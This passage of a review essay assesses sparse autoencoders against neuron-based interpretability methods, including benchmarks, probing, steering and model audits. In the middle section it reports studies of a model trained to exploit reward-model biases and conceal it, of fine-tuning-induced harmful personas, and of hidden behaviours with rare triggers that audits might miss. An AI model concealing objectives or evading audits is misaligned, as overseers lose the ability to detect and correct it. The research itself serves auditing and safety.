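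The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew wider. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the rest stayed at roughly the same share of the total variance at fixed L0. If both trends continue, even an extremely wide dictionary will leave some error of each kind. This fits Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4, in which about a fifth of the variance remains however wide the dictionary gets.

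The unpredictable part of the error raises the model's prediction loss in proportion to its size. It also seems to contain fewer features that a dictionary could still learn than the predictable part does. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part, and the one for the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less well and had latents that were harder to interpret. Searching for a better combination of latents for each vector reduced the unpredictable part only slightly. Predicting some of it from the outputs of autoencoders earlier in the model reduced it more.

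The extrapolation of these trends uses autoencoders with an L0 of about 60, and the unpredictable part fell when L0 was higher. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results also suggest that 60 is too low for Gemma 2 2B. Allowing more active latents may therefore improve fidelity more than adding latents to the dictionary.

An error's direction could matter as well as its size. Engels and colleagues describe an earlier finding that reconstruction errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size. Two follow-up studies found that this difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activation vector towards another. This suggests that reconstruction errors are large but not unusually harmful for their size.

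### Autoencoders on random networks

A dictionary could score well because text is full of patterns, even if the target model had learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a later version of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some fully trained and others with random weights. The autoencoders had an expansion factor of 64, which gives 262,144 latents for the largest model.

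A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder. Given passages with certain tokens marked, it then judged whether the marks fitted the description. In the larger models, latents from trained and random networks scored about equally well. Only a control in which every token got a new random vector each time it appeared scored near chance. In the smallest models, random networks scored lower than trained ones, which is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' findings in their one-layer transformer.

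Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. In random networks, most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. This difference counts against the obvious reading that the latents reflect the text and not the model. A latent that fires only on the word "bridge" is easy to describe, so it gets a high score whether or not the model has learned anything about bridges. The paper's later title therefore attributes the problem to the metrics. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with random networks and better measures of abstractness.

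Latents in Claude 3 Sonnet are evidence that some dictionaries capture learned structure. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on activations from text, but a Golden Gate Bridge latent in their 34-million-latent dictionary also fires on pictures of the bridge. Many other latents respond to the same concept in several languages. There is no reason to expect a random network to represent a photograph and a phrase along the same direction.

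A second control experiment keeps the trained language model but makes part of the autoencoder random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 on Llama 3 8B. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values in one version and the encoder's weights in another. In a third, the decoder's directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

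| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts by changing latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These small gaps seriously weaken such scores as proof that a dictionary has found the model's features. They are weaker evidence that the dictionaries learned nothing, because every version had parts that could learn. The third version had a lot of freedom, since a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with an entirely new direction. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream typically have a cosine of only 0.02.

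Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. They generated the activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and gave the autoencoders the correct width and L0. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. TopK recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200.

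The test is hard because 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions overlap far more than the same number would in a real residual stream. Still, it shows that a dictionary can have the right width and reconstruct its inputs fairly well but miss most of the features.

### Benchmarks and their reliability

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses eight measures to compare autoencoders on more than reconstruction. It covers more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, trained on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M.

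Wider dictionaries gave better reconstructions and latents that were easier to describe, but in most designs they were worse at keeping concepts separate. Absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders. Most designs also got worse at spurious correlation removal. In this task, researchers train a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, so that it confuses profession with gender. They then switch off the latents most closely linked to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Wider dictionaries did worse even when the researchers switched off more latents, except in the Matryoshka design, which generally improved with width. Karvonen and colleagues trained all widths on the same amount of data, so the widest dictionaries may have had too little.

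Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the SAEBench measures. One test scored the same 65,000-latent autoencoder five times with different random seeds. Another tracked the scores of four autoencoders during training, when scores on a good measure should improve. A third used artificial data with 16,384 known features.

Spurious correlation removal failed badly as a measure of autoencoder quality. With 500 latents switched off, its score fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. For two of the four autoencoders, the score fell even at the usual setting of ten latents. On the artificial data, the score was negatively correlated with true quality when many latents were switched off. A related measure, targeted probe perturbation, also failed. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both.

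The other measures were noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. This weakens part of the SAEBench evidence that extra width harms ordinary dictionaries. The evidence on absorption is unaffected, because Chanin did not audit that measure. The most reliable measure was a probing test with 113 datasets, from a study of whether autoencoders help detect known concepts.

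### Detecting known concepts

An ordinary linear probe uses all *d* numbers in the activation vector to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, while an autoencoder probe uses the activities of a few latents. The latents are computed from the activation vector, so they cannot contain information that the vector lacks. But if each latent stands for a single concept, a probe that uses them might need fewer examples or cope better with mislabelled ones.

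In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for this advantage in 113 classification tasks, mainly on Gemma 2 9B. They used dictionaries with 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, and built each probe from the 16 or 128 latents whose activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They did this once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without.

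With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly as a result. Autoencoder probes also gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, with very uneven classes, or with wrong labels on up to half the training data. Dictionary width made little difference, but a higher L0 helped.

Autoencoder probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99 (the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one). When the team translated the text into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase.

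An earlier Anthropic study reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain it. When their own autoencoder probes read only the last token, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still read only one token. When the baselines could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

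Reconstruction quality was also a poor guide to usefulness. Across eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024, the team found only a slight, statistically insignificant upward trend in probing performance. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by the same team, warns that reconstruction loss may not be a good proxy for the tasks researchers care about.

The probing study does include some cases where latents were helpful. One latent from the dictionary with 1 million latents responds to ungrammatical text, and its activations often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the labels turned out to be wrong. When three language models classified 1,000 sentences, their majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of them. Another latent fired mainly on punctuation, but it distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's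 because the AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. Logistic regression could also reveal these flaws in the datasets, though the team noticed them first through the latents.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which worked very well and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of its fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. Its other reasons included failed attempts to remove knowledge from models, known faults such as absorption, and a shortage of convincing successes.

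DeepMind kept working on autoencoders after the decision and released *Gemma Scope 2* nine months later, but the team's aims had changed. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a move away from complete explanations of models and towards methods that researchers can test on concrete tasks. One of its examples is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being evaluated, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

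### Steering

To steer a model with a latent, researchers add a multiple of the latent's direction to the activation vectors as the model generates text, or hold the latent's activity at a high value. Templeton and colleagues showed that this can change Claude 3 Sonnet's behaviour in ways that match what the latents seem to represent. It is harder to show that steering this way works better than the alternatives.

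Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. They asked the models to bring each concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three separate scores from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one gives zero overall. They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text.

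| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen by its published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder latent, chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

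Difference in means is a very simple method. It takes the average activation vector for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It did better than the autoencoder on both tasks, but its lead in steering was modest. There it won on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win, compared with 94.5% for prompting.

The last two rows of the table show that bad labels caused much of the poor detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the best latent for each concept, detection rose almost to the level of the leading methods. Steering did not improve, so a latent that detects a concept well may still work poorly for steering the model toward it.

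Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, had more success with better labels. They used Gemma 2 9B and dictionaries with 131,000 latents, and took their labels from the tags that people attach to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. They measured how closely each latent's activity matched each tag, removed latents that had little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as the LoRA result from *AxBench*, though prompting was still better.

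Jørgensen and Hansen's result partly answers the earlier one from Wu and colleagues, but the two tests differ. Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and tested how well each method could produce them. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that their dictionary already represented best, and compared the scores with LoRA's scores on a different set of concepts. Their result shows that some latents steer well, which is useful only to someone who wants one of those concepts.

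Steering is also evidence that latents do more than describe text. When the team chose latents only by when they fired, without checking their effects, steering worked nearly as well. Dictionaries with higher and lower L0 also performed similarly. Jørgensen and Hansen still regard steering as "controlled damage" to the model, better suited to checking what a latent means than to everyday use.

### Discovering unknown concepts

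Most of the successes concern a different kind of task. Kantamneni and colleagues mention three from 2024. In one, researchers used latents to find and remove bias in a classifier. In another, researchers found unwanted features in a model trained to predict human preferences. In the third, researchers with few labelled examples stopped a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern used in code. Each study covered a single case, and the baselines varied in quality.

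Anthropic set up a more demanding test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Researchers trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of the systems that score its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders among other methods. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the exercise does not show how much the autoencoders contributed.

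The dictionary has a clearer role in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. To find out why, researchers compared the activity of about two million latents before and after fine-tuning, then steered with those whose activity had risen most. One of them responds to text in the voice of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. The dictionary let the researchers find this latent without having to guess in advance that a "toxic persona" was involved.

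Sparse autoencoders have also been useful for studying models of scientific data, where people cannot simply read the input. Researchers from the Arc Institute and Goodfire trained a dictionary with 32,768 latents on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Some latents marked the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, and one responded to viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. Biologists already knew about these structures, so researchers could check the latents, but the structures were not new discoveries.

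*Position* (2025) proposes that researchers use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts and other methods to act on known ones, a rule that fits most of these results. Someone who already knows what to look for can collect examples and train a probe. For Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe has 3,585 parameters, while an autoencoder with 131,072 latents has about 940 million. Someone without a concept in mind has no examples to collect, but can at least search through an autoencoder's latents.

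*AxBench* supports this division of labour, although its scores do not show it. Wu and colleagues also trained supervised directions for 16,000 concepts and found that these performed better than latents at a lower cost. However, they took the list of concepts from the labels of public autoencoders.

The rule does not mean that sparse autoencoders are reliable at discovery. A latent's label may be wrong, and the latent may reflect a pattern in the text that the model does not use. Researchers therefore need to test each finding by other means, as OpenAI did by steering. They can also misread a genuine latent. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warn that a model can represent lies without telling them.

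Missing concepts are a more serious problem for audits. Dictionaries tend to leave out rare features, and different training runs find different features. An audit that finds no suspicious latents is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe, though finding one is a reason to investigate further.

The rarer a concept is, the wider the dictionary needed to discover it. Fine-tuning on bad examples changed GPT-4o's behaviour across many subjects, so the relevant latent was active often enough to stand out among two million latents. A hidden behaviour that depends on a rare trigger would be much harder to find, because the trigger might get its own latent only in a far wider dictionary. An auditor who suspected a particular kind of trigger could train a narrower dictionary on text that contains it, but would already know much of what the audit was meant to discover.

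## Reading a model without a wide dictionary

Using a model's own neurons as the units of an explanation adds no parameters. Researchers turned to dictionaries in 2023 because neurons looked unreadable, a view based partly on the ratings in which the median neuron scored 0. In 2026 several groups re-examined whether neurons are readable, using newer models and better tools. If they are right that neurons are readable, the overhead of a wide dictionary is avoidable, at least in the MLP layers, the only part of a transformer that has neurons.

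### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for a model's behaviour on one task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how many units a circuit needs when the units are neurons and when they are latents. The main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural. Each sentence was paired with one whose subject differed in number, so the correct verb differed too. The sentences followed four templates. The team used 300 pairs to choose the units for each circuit and 40 others to test it.

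To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activity and measured how far the model still preferred the correct verb:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. C is the model with only the circuit working normally, M is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. A circuit that does the task as well as the intact model scores 1. A second measure, completeness, fixes the circuit's units at their averages and leaves everything else working. It should be 0; otherwise, units outside the circuit can also do the task.

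Earlier comparisons had found neurons much worse than latents. Arora and colleagues changed two things, starting with where they measured. Previous work had used the MLP's output, after a final matrix, the down-projection, has mixed all the neurons into *d* numbers. Like the residual stream, this output has no preferred axes. The team measured the neurons before the down-projection, where the nonlinear function has acted on each one separately, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

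The second change was to the method for deciding which units matter. A unit's importance is roughly the change in its activity between the two sentences, multiplied by the slope of m with respect to that activity. The slope varies between one sentence and the other, so the usual method, integrated gradients, averages it at several points. This took ten backward passes through the model in the team's set-up, and the result can be noisy in deep models. The team replaced it with RelP, which needs only one backward pass because it freezes the parts of the computation that make the model nonlinear, such as the attention weights and the normalisation factors, at their values for the sentence in question. The team used the frozen model only to choose the units, and tested the circuits on the original model.

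With both changes, about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues needed about as many latents from the *Llama Scope* autoencoders that read the MLP output, which have 32,768 latents per layer. They found further support in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In a second task, the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing their activity changed the answer.

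The finding is relevant to the last of the four premises for width, that a readable decomposition gives each feature its own latent. For tracing a circuit, the model's own neurons can be as sparse as a dictionary's latents, and using them introduces no reconstruction error. But a short list of neurons may still be hard to interpret. The 200 neurons could control the verb in these templates even if each served several unrelated functions in other texts, and the agreement task cannot show whether they do.

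### Rereading the classic examples

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that made polysemantic neurons well known. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and his colleagues misread their evidence.

The main evidence was a circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1, in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. The team interpreted this as superposition, with "car" stored among the dog neurons for later neurons to read out. When Cammarata returned to the circuit, he found that no later neuron reads that combination, so it cannot be a way of storing anything. The team had published no other circuit of this kind, and he knows of none from anyone else.

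He has also changed his mind about the neuron for cats and cars, which he now thinks responds to a V shape that both have in common, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The original paper had ruled out a subtle shared feature.

The last layer of InceptionV1 had been the worst case, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. When he retrained the network with now-standard architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones had neurons for coarser concepts rather than for mixtures of unrelated things. For example, a small version had one neuron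 for many kinds of car, where a larger version had several.

These results weaken the case for the first premise, that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A network with too few dimensions may merge similar things instead of overlapping unrelated ones. The results do not refute the premise, though, because an image classifier has far fewer things to represent than a language model, and discrediting one example of superposition does not rule out others.

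For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. A neuron in a modern MLP multiplies two signals, so its activity can be strongly positive or strongly negative. He calls each sign a pole and judges it separately. By his estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. An OpenAI project that he started in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports what appears to be the same result, that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half the variance for 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. The model, the tools and the standard of success have all changed, so the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

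Cammarata warns against relying on the 90% figure, because it depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Some of its activations that seemed unrelated turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat". The labelling tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

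Cammarata thinks most of the remaining untidiness comes from neurons that gain new triggers by association. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A reader who saw only the first and last triggers would call the neuron polysemantic. A determined person can find some link between almost any two triggers, so watching a neuron acquire them one after another is better evidence. Cammarata did this when he retrained InceptionV1's original design and followed its least legible neurons.

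Counting by pole also means that a high share of clean poles is compatible with some superposition. Suppose a neuron's positive pole responds to legal text and its negative pole to recipes. Both poles count as clean because each responds to one kind of text, but two unrelated features still share one number with opposite signs. This is the simplest form of superposition, and small toy networks learn it when features are rare. A high share of clean poles does make a model's parts easier to label.

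*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that three other researchers were unimpressed by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it misleads the public about the state of the field, since he estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

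### Measuring sparsity and testing descriptions

In November, Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations on each forward pass raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. If the normal loss were 2, it would rise by about 0.06, as though the model had 6% more equally likely options for each token. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

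They then studied what the strong activations do by tracing which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped these small circuits into "modes", each with a different function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. The team acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

To test whether a short text can capture a neuron's function, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The team put the descriptions to three uses:

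- A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's activity token by token where the neuron fires strongly. Putting the simulated values in place of the neuron repaired 73% of the damage that removing it had caused, as a share of the most that was repairable.
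- A model used a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of the three results, because random text is easy to rule out and even a much too broad description could pass that test. The simulation test is harder to pass with a vague description, because the simulation has to get the activation strength right on each token and is scored by its effect on the model. However, this test covers only strong activations.

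Tigges and colleagues took their sparsity figures from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons each model needed on each token. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

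| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The largest model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer, while a typical public autoencoder has fewer than 100 active latents per token. The comparison is loose because so few latents might not keep the loss within the same limit, but it suggests that for a full account of one token in a large dense model, neurons require fewer parameters and leave far more active units to read. This is consistent with the 200 neurons in the agreement circuits, which only have to explain the choice between two forms of a verb.

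inneratom-ai also found that the headline figure of 92.2% leaves out part of the model. Each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Goodfire did not remove any of its neurons. Counting those, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, though 12% is enough if one ranks all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert a narrow range of tokens. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not yet run that check on Goodfire's model, where a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it.

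This evidence supports the premise that only a few things are active at once, but "few" means hundreds or thousands of neurons per layer. It doesn't show what happens on strange inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, glitch tokens and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. This is reasonable because much of the point of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, and a neuron that barely affects the average loss could still matter when a rare trigger appears.

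### What a neuron adds

Most neuron labels describe the text that makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied each neuron's effect on the model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project for Anthropic's Fellows programme. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream. They interpreted that vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, Anthropic's method for reading out the concepts a model represents in its intermediate layers.

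One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when it fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it fires for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron, and an automated description of those inputs doesn't identify what they share.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so if it served two unrelated purposes, the neuron would add both whenever it fired with the same sign. Because this seems to be rare, the result is evidence against heavy superposition in what neurons write. It shows less about what they detect, because the John neuron still has two unrelated triggers, and telling which one is present requires looking at the context or at other neurons.

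Individual facts are harder to locate. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model arrived at it, but no single unit represented the fact itself. An auditor who wants one item to check per fact would have a reason to prefer a dictionary, if it is wide enough to include that item.

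A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on practical tasks. An AI agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activated them most strongly and their J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Comparing each neuron before and after fine-tuning also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model. This last result is the most direct challenge to dictionaries, because their best record is in finding the unexpected, but the comparison requires the original model.

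### Where superposition could remain

A model can have readable neurons even if its residual stream is crowded. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. The residual stream needs compression more because it has fewer dimensions and every layer communicates through it. Superposition in the neurons as well would add too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also cites results from VPD, a Goodfire method for interpreting a model's parameters, in which MLP layers had fewer working components than neurons.

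On this view the first premise is true of the residual stream, where researchers most often train sparse autoencoders. Nobody can read the stream's numbers one by one, but one can write out the sum that produced them:

x = token embedding + attention outputs + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

where each a is a neuron's activity and each w is its fixed output vector. By the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the sum includes 458,752 such vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 for every dimension. The widest *Llama Scope* dictionaries have 32. The model's own neurons are thus already an overcomplete set of directions, and a stream with more features than dimensions need not require a second one.

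Attention has no neurons, so this way of reading the stream doesn't explain its outputs, and researchers need another way to break them down. The sum is also long, and neurons in different layers may repeat or cancel one another, whereas an autoencoder summarises the result in a few latents.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), written two months before Cammarata's essay, takes the older view that neurons are polysemantic and that each activation contributes to several features, depending on context. It also describes a problem with the connections between units that neither clean neurons nor a wider dictionary would remove. One unit affects a later one through the residual stream, and the strength of the connection depends on how much the direction the first writes overlaps with the direction the second reads. Because there are so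 many directions in so few dimensions, most pairs overlap a little, and the weights therefore include connections that play no useful part in the computation. Many such connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

Some evidence contradicts the picture of clean neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that, in several language models, even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept were consistently polysemantic. Different concepts activated the same neuron at different strengths, with little overlap. If this is common, an auditor who concentrates on a neuron's strongest activations will mostly see one concept and miss those in lower ranges. Goodfire would presumably reply that weak activations hardly matter, and the 2.9% figure supports this for the average token, but a concept could still matter a great deal on a few tokens.

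In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) disputes the premise that each feature is a direction, on which dictionaries depend. Hewitt trained one steering vector that produces four different behaviours when added to a model's activations at four different strengths. He also trained pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards a third, unrelated one. Neither should happen if strength only made a feature more intense and features added up. Although Hewitt trained the vectors to have these properties, and did not show that models use such vectors in ordinary text, his results show that a direction alone does not determine an effect. This is a warning for people who label neurons by their output vectors as well as for those who label latents.

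### Descriptions in words

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of latents with text. One language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into a description, and another, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an approximation of the vector. Because words can be combined freely, the method needs no separate unit for each concept and no choice of width. It does not rely on the second or fourth premise, since a description is not a sum of directions and does not give each feature its own slot.

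The method needs many parameters even without a wide dictionary. If both parts start as full copies of the target model, they add about twice its parameter count, however many concepts the descriptions can express. For Llama 3.1 8B, that would be 16 billion parameters. One autoencoder with 131,072 latents has about 1 billion, and a set covering all 32 layers has 34 billion, so which method is smaller depends on whether one pair of models can serve many layers.

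Reading is the larger burden. A verbalizer of that size would take about 1.6 trillion operations to write 100 tokens about one activation vector, roughly 1,500 times as many as the autoencoder's encoder needs. This might be acceptable for investigating a few suspicious tokens, but hardly for monitoring everything a model processes.

Smaller versions may be enough for some purposes. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, hosts one that Andy Xu trained for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. It worked surprisingly well for simple concepts but failed to reproduce more complex results, such as detecting a model planning ahead in a poem. Accurate reconstruction shows that the text carries information the reconstructor can use, but the text may not be true as a human reader would understand it.

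### Building a model with fewer connections

Developers could also train the target model itself to have sparse circuits, for example by forcing most of its weights to zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections to trace, which could also remove some of the interference between units. This method needs no additional parameters.

Training with sparse weights moves the compute from the dictionary to the model's own training run. Training Llama 3.1 8B took about 450 times as much compute as training a 131,072-latent autoencoder for every layer would take, so retraining a model just to make it readable would take far more compute than training a dictionary. A developer who was going to train a model anyway would need only the extra compute that sparse weights require, but would also have to accept any loss of ability they cause. The method tries to produce a new model whose neurons are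 good enough units of analysis, and it leaves the premises about existing models unchanged. It cannot explain a model already in use, and if developers keep a denser model for real work because it performs better, the sparse model is only indirect evidence about how the denser one works.
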